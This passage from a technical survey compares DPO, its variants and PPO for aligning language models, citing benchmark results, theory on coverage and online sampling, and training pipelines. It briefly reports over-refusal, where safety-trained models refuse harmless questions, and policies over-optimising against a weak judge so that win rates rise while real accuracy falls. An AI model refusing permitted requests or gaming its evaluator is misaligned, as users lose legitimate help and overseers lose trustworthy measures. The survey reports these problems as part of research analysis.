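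The rule replaces a grid search over $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with one pass over the data. The exact percentile seems to matter little, since moving it from 95 to 90 on one dataset, or from 99.9 to 97 on another, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by only about a point. The LeakyReLU matters far more. Without it, the squared loss pulled pairs that had passed the target back towards it, as IPO does, and the score fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%.

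### Does any variant beat well-tuned DPO?

Papers that introduce a variant usually report that it beats DPO. *SimPO* reports consistent gains over existing methods, and Fan and colleagues report gains over both DPO and SimPO. The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 win rates, length-corrected first and raw second:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2 / 38.1 | 43.8 / 38.0 | 47.1 / 39.1 |
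| Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairs from a stronger reward model | 51.9 / 50.8 | 55.6 / 49.6 | 57.5 / 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 70.4 / 66.9 | 72.4 / 65.0 | 75.4 / 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.3 / 17.9 | 30.2 / 32.1 | 33.2 / 36.5 |

In the first three rows, SimPO and ξ-DPO have raw win rates within two points of DPO's and clearly improve on it only after length correction. The newer losses seem to have produced shorter answers that appeal to the judge about as much, which is useful but not a general improvement in quality. R-DPO, which adds a length correction to DPO, did not have this effect, since its length-corrected win rates in the same experiments were at most 1.1 points above DPO's. By contrast, CPO's raw win rates for Llama 3 and Mistral are about 5 points above its corrected ones, as expected from its bias towards longer answers.

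Both measures rose sharply only for Mistral 7B. It is still unclear how much of such gains comes from the loss and how much from tuning. For example, ORPO scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr, a DPO model trained from the same base with $\beta$ at 0.1, scored 13.4%. Liu, Liu and Cohan then lowered $\beta$ to 0.01 and reached 16.3% with DPO. They took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard and didn't tune ORPO further, so their comparison may instead be unfair to ORPO.

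Tuning every loss equally thoroughly takes a lot of compute. Chen, Villar and Hayou note that each candidate learning rate normally needs its own run, and comparing several losses multiplies the number of runs. The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues is valuable because they did this tuning. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight losses, started all of them from the same SFT models, and added a $\beta$ to the two losses that lacked one, including ORPO.

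On Reddit summaries, with a 3B Llama model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, with DPO at 91.2%. On Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, SimPO scored 21.5%, ORPO 20.9%, IPO 19.1% and DPO 19.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so SimPO may have a small advantage there, but its lead could also be due to chance. SimPO also had the best Arena-Hard score for Mistral 7B, while IPO led on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. This fits SimPO's good results with Mistral in the table above, and makes it less likely that tuning alone explains them.

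Results differed more between two kinds of loss. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four push each answer towards its own target, regardless of the other's score. This second group reached only 13.5% to 17.3% on Arena-Hard with the 8B model, and did worse than the first group on every measure with Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these losses use some of the model's capacity to shift both answers' scores up or down together, which doesn't help distinguish the answers. With 3B models the two groups were much closer.

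They also found that the reference model helped when the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of its data. In that range, DPO and IPO generally did better than the losses without a reference. With 10% of the data or more, all the losses came close to their best results.

These results give little reason to expect that changing the loss will improve answers more than tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate in DPO. The better reasons to use a variant are practical, since R-DPO is worth trying when answers grow too long, and SimPO when running the reference model takes too much time.

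All this evidence comes from summaries and general chat. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared five losses on a different task, writing product reviews in the style of a particular Amazon customer. DPO scored 0.355 for films and 0.371 for music on ROUGE-1, measured against the customer's real review. KTO was just behind, with 0.352 and 0.364, followed by ORPO and CPO. IPO scored far lower, with 0.252 and 0.161. KTO led narrowly on ROUGE-L, a related measure based on word order. This was a preliminary test to choose a loss for the main experiments. Jin and colleagues describe no separate tuning for each method, so IPO's low scores may be due more to its settings than to the loss.

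## Fixed pairs, freshly sampled pairs and reinforcement learning

Most of the runs described so far used pairs collected before training began. The trained policy's answers may not resemble the ones in those pairs. PPO and online versions of DPO instead sample answers from the policy during training and score them. This takes more computation, and researchers disagree about how much it helps and why.

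### Answers that the pairs do not contain

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the log-ratios of its two answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* explains that a policy that minimises the loss will therefore still minimise it if the probabilities of all the answers in the data for a prompt are multiplied by the same factor, however the remaining probability is spread over other answers. For example, if a policy that minimises the loss gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a policy that gives them 0.4 and 0.1 and writes gibberish the other half of the time has the same loss.

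*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* builds a counterexample from this. The reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. The only pair prefers the first answer to the second. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by giving the second answer zero probability, however it splits the probability between the other two, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the loss. PPO can't produce that policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite. More generally, the paper proves that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of the policies that do so.

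The example is extreme because a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, and because a pair in which one answer is always preferred implies an infinite reward gap, the problem that IPO was designed to solve. PPO also depends on its reward model, and could shift probability to the third answer if that answer had a small reference probability and the reward model badly overrated it. However, PPO would sample the third answer during training, so the reward model and the KL penalty could both lower its probability again.

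### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem about coverage, which is how well the data represent the answers that a policy might write. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model and measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

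If the reference model rarely writes an answer, a mistake in that answer's reward adds little to the average error on the data. The same mistake matters much more if the trained policy writes that answer often, and $C$ limits how much more. When the average squared error of the learned reward on the data is $\varepsilon$, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

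For DPO, the bound needs a $C$ that holds for every possible policy, which Song and colleagues call global coverage. For RLHF, $C$ only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can be from that model. The reference model is itself a candidate solution with no KL penalty, so the best policy's extra reward over the reference model must be at least as large as its penalty. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the extra reward is at most $2R$, so the KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$.

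DPO has no such limit, even when its implicit rewards are nearly correct. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each and gives C one in a billion, and the best policy at a $\beta$ of 1 gives A and B 0.8 and 0.2. If both implicit rewards are 0.1 too low, the gap between them is still right, so the DPO loss doesn't change, but the probabilities of A and B fall to 0.72 and 0.18. The remaining 10% can all go to C, which raises the KL divergence from about 0.2 to 1.8. If the reference probability of C were zero, as in the proof by Song and colleagues, the divergence would be infinite.

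These worst-case results show that a bad policy can satisfy the DPO loss, but they don't show that gradient descent will find one. The bounds are also too loose to predict anything about a real model. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on an answer with a reference log-probability of −100, $C$ is about $10^{43}$, and Song and colleagues note that the local version of $C$ can also be exponentially large.

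A neural network also generalises to answers outside the data, which can help or harm. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers whose scores depend on two shared features. The first answer has only the first feature, the third has only the second feature, and the second answer has half of each. All three start with a probability of one third. If the data contain only pairs in which the second answer beats the first, DPO moves weight from the first feature to the second, which raises the third answer's score most. After a shift that puts the scores at −1, 0 and 1, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred answer has become less likely, but this likelihood displacement is desirable if the third answer is the best one.

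The theory suggests a cheap remedy, which they call hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It keeps the ordinary DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. Nobody has to label the samples, so there is no reward model. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
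| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and wrote better summaries. This fits the idea that some of DPO's departure from the reference model is in answers the data do not cover and does not improve the output. HyPO still scored below published results for PPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, its gain over DPO was smaller, with a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7% against 28.4%, and the experiment trained only the last four layers.

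### The case that both routes should give the same result

Sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people prefer, and fitting a reward model to the pairs may even lose some. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions RLHF still ends at the same policy as direct training on the pairs. The proof assumes that the reward model can express exactly the same set of rewards as the policy's log-probabilities, and that training finds the exact optimum of each objective. With a reference model, it also assumes that the policy can represent the optimum. The result does not depend on how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

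Their experiments contradict the ideal result. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both the offline and online versions, so the optimiser could not explain any difference. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and they paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With the same hyperparameters and number of updates, the online version had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as they reduced the dataset to smaller and smaller fractions.

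Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Generating pairs for nearly three times as many prompts hardly improved the result, so having more samples was not the reason. A further online round still helped when training started from pairs that the SFT model itself had written, so the variety of the original data was not the whole reason. They accept that coverage plays a part but doubt that it explains everything, since online and offline training in these experiments had the same form of regularisation.

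They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than the policy's own log-probabilities did, even though both came from the same checkpoint and the same pairs, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. On this account, RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the pairs and then considers only policies optimal for such a reward, while DPO has to search among all policies.

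This agrees with the analysis by Shi and colleagues, who traced the policy's extra complexity to its need to predict the rest of an answer at every token. They also calculated how quickly error can fall with more data in the constructed task mentioned earlier, where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ pairs, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a reward model limited to rules with few features can reach about $k \log d / n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error would be roughly 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. Developers don't normally set an explicit limit on the number of features when they train reward models, so in practice a bias towards simple rules would have to come from something else.

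If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training should have no advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. They tested two such tasks. For two-word summaries, an online round improved the win rate by only about 1 point. When the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't assess without in effect knowing that summary, the online round brought no improvement.

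The two-word test cannot distinguish their explanation from one based on coverage, because there are far fewer possible two-word answers, so a fixed dataset can represent them much better. The word-overlap test is more convincing because its summaries were the usual length. However, both tests use small models and one kind of task, and it is hard to measure in advance whether one task is "simpler" than another.

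### The original DPO experiments

In 2023, DPO appeared to work at least as well as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues first compared the two on the film-review task described earlier, with GPT-2 Large as the policy and the sentiment classifier's score as the reward. They did 22 training runs across four methods, varying the setting that controls how far each policy can move from the reference model. For PPO this setting was the target KL divergence, which ranged from 3 to 12, and for DPO it was $\beta$, which ranged from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

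DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO runs that had direct access to the classifier's scores. But the task suits DPO well. The pairs were the model's own continuations, and the classifier labelled them without errors. Gaps in the data also matter little, because a film review can be positive in many ways.

The summarisation experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and the largest in the paper. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate fell much further than DPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

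Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the preference is probably real but could be slight. When GPT-4 compared the same two models, it preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time if its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% if it didn't, so the winner depended on the prompt.

The dialogue experiment had no usable PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on Anthropic HH, but could not get it to beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, which generates 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, and DPO did about as well. The paper established that DPO works and is much easier to run than PPO, but it did not compare DPO with a carefully tuned PPO model at a size that anyone would deploy.

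### PPO after more careful tuning

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* shows how much PPO's results depend on tuning. On introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark, an SFT model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% within five attempts. Training it with a basic version of PPO, with a batch size of 64, cut this to 18.0%, which would have made PPO look useless in a comparison. Normalising the advantages, which measure how much better each token turned out than expected, restored the score to 38.1%. A larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

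With all three changes, PPO beat DPO in every experiment in the paper, though sometimes narrowly. On Anthropic HH, with GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's answer won 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's won 30%, with the rest tied.

The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ten of which were run on the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4% and DPO none. The DPO model, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than its own, produced meaningless fragments of code. This collapse may have had more to do with that particular run than with DPO in general, since a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have avoided it. But an iterative version of DPO that trained on the model's own programs also did worse than the SFT model, solving 3.2% of the problems.

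PPO's advantage on code also depended on model size. On the introductory APPS problems, a 7B model's score fell from 30.0% to 29.4% after PPO.

The safety experiments in the same paper show how strongly DPO depends on its data. The pairs came from SafeRLHF, where each answer has a label for safety. If both answers were safe, the more helpful one counted as preferred, and otherwise the safer one did. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with helpfulness measured relative to an existing model:

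| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on safe answers | 99.6 | +4.47 |

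An SFT stage on safe answers made the reference model more like the preferred data, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16 points. Removing pairs whose answers had the same safety label raised safety further, much as keeping mainly mixed pairs helped in the refusal experiments. However, only pairs of two safe answers taught the model to be helpful, so removing them undid the gain in helpfulness. The paper's main comparison with PPO uses this filtered version of DPO.

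Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was far less helpful. A model can reach a high safety rate by refusing anything that looks risky, including harmless questions (over-refusal). The safety rate doesn't measure over-refusal, so a test of a safety-trained model needs harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

### A comparison on equal data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on a broader set of skills. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model. On each of five preference datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and fitted a reward model for PPO. Scores are averages over six kinds of skill, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

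| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference in coding | Difference in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 |
| Anthropic HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. Its average advantage in safety was 2.3 points, but almost all of that came from the Chatbot Arena pairs, which are collected from volunteers who compare anonymous chatbots and often seem to prefer the less cautious one. Training on these pairs cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

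PPO's advantage in coding is more consistent. DPO left the model worse at coding than the SFT model on three of the five datasets, while PPO slightly improved its coding on all five. PPO models were also more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. DPO did better on truthfulness, by 2.5 points on average.

The choice of data affected scores much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO models on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena's 2024 data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. A developer with poor pairs would therefore gain more from replacing them than from switching to PPO.

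Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one nearly doubled the gain from using the reward model to pick the best of several answers, but the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The exception was mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

These comparisons all date from 2024 and use models that are now several generations old. Well-tuned PPO consistently beats DPO on fixed pairs, by a little in general chat and by more in code.

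### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed pairs with new ones. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, describe the loop as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The training code forms candidate pairs from these answers and selects some of them.
3. A judge, which can be a reward model or a strong language model, decides which answer in each pair is better.
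4. The optimiser updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The updated policy writes answers to the next batch.

Iterative DPO follows the same steps in larger rounds. The policy generates answers to thousands of prompts and is trained on all the resulting pairs before it generates new answers. This is easier to organise, since generation and training can run separately, but by the end of a round the pairs come from an older version of the policy.

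Either way, answers that gain probability by accident can now appear in the next pairs. If the policy from the start of this section produced gibberish half the time, most new pairs would contain some, and the judge would mark it as rejected. Online DPO still needs to generate text and needs something to judge it, but unlike PPO it doesn't train a value model.

The versions differ in whether they update the reference model. Oh and colleagues keep the SFT model as the reference throughout. The loop in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and the safety experiment above both replace the reference with the latest policy after each round, so, as in TR-DPO, nothing limits the total drift.

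The way the policy samples its answers can bring online DPO closer to RLHF. Shi and colleagues analyse a method called PILAF, in which some pairs contain two ordinary samples and others contain one sample that exaggerates the policy's changes from the reference model and one that softens them:

$$y_1 \sim \pi_\theta^{\,1+\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\beta}, \qquad y_2 \sim \pi_\theta^{\,1-\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta}$$

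Both distributions must be rescaled so that each sums to one. With the right mixture, the gradient of the online DPO loss approximates that of the RLHF objective if the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones. The paper also shows that when the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

Online training can also over-optimise against the judge, as in RLHF. Oh and colleagues tested judges of very different quality. With DeBERTa, a small and weak judge, some policies reached win rates above 90% as judged by DeBERTa itself, while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Stronger judges did less damage and gave much lower win rates. Sampling from the policy therefore fixes the problem of missing answers only if the judge can recognise bad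 answers.

### Which pairs to train on

A policy can generate more answers than it is practical for a judge to compare, and a fixed dataset may contain pairs that make the trained model worse. Both problems require a method for selecting pairs.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* derives how one DPO step changes an answer's probability when other answers don't affect it. The answer becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins fewer. For example, an answer that wins 70% of the time loses probability if the policy predicts 80%. The change is also proportional to how often the answer appears in the data, so good answers have to appear regularly for training to reinforce them. This is a reason to sample from an improved policy in each round. In a real model, answers with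 related meanings affect one another, so the rule describes only a tendency.

Some pairs seem to be too hard for the model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss under a model that had not trained on it. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, used it to score the other half, and repeated this with three different splits. The ranking was similar across training runs, so difficulty seems to be a property of the pair rather than of the training run.

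They then trained four SFT models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on only the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback this meant the easiest 50%, and on a smaller, cleaner dataset the easiest 60%. All the models did better than when trained on the full data. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main problem. Changing the learning rate did not help either.

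Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. For Qwen 2.5 models trained on the smaller dataset, results were best with the easiest 64% of the pairs at 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed what a model can learn, and report that leaving them out improves AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9% to 16% over DPO.

The gain is large, but training six models on half the data each takes as much compute as three full runs, which would be enough for a decent search over $\beta$ and the learning rate. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off for UltraFeedback from earlier results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with a reward model as the judge, so their final scores on that benchmark are not a fully independent test.

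Elaborate methods of selecting pairs have so far achieved little in online DPO. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with an active method, which picks the prompts where the policy is least certain and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with LoRA for helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following. The active method did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and it did worse on Qwen3 1.7B with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Each cycle also took about 20 times as long.

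Active selection did make one fragile model more stable. When Gemma 2B trained for harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so some runs collapsed and others did not. With active selection, the average loss was only 0.4 points. Oh and colleagues tested just one active method, so a better one may exist. They suggest that any random sample is useful because the policy's own answers are already varied and relevant enough.

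Olmo 3 pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, which makes selection less necessary because the difference between the models should give nearly every pair a clear winner. Most of these pairs would probably count as easy by Gao and colleagues' measure, though nobody seems to have checked.

The policy writes neither answer in such a pair, so the coverage argument applies in full. The policy may also learn whatever else distinguishes the large model from the small one, such as its tone or the typical length of its answers. Pairs from the policy itself avoid this, because both answers have the same style, but they need a judge that can detect smaller differences.

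### DPO's place in current training

Developers now usually use both DPO and reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no reward model or human preferences. It also suits the tasks on which DPO did worst in the comparisons above. DPO remains useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness.

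Apertus 1.5, which Xu and colleagues describe in their 2026 report, combines the methods in this order:

1. Continued pretraining on text, images and audio.
2. SFT, followed by a further SFT stage on long documents.
3. RLVR.
4. DPO.
5. For the 8B model only, a stage called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which trains the model to follow a published charter of principles.

The released 70B model is the output of the DPO stage. The team also published a checkpoint from each main stage, so others can measure what DPO added or removed.

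The 8B model trains on online preference pairs, and the 70B model trains on a mixture of offline and online pairs. Because of the sampling bug mentioned earlier, the 8B tuning runs were closer to a single round of iterative DPO than to online DPO.

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use the opposite order, with DPO after SFT and RLVR at the end. Both orders are defensible. If DPO comes first, reinforcement learning starts from a better model and can repair any damage DPO did to skills that a program can check. If DPO comes last, no later training stage can undo the style it teaches, but DPO can weaken the skills that reinforcement learning has just improved. The 70B Apertus sweeps described earlier show this risk, as one setting improved chat but badly damaged coding.
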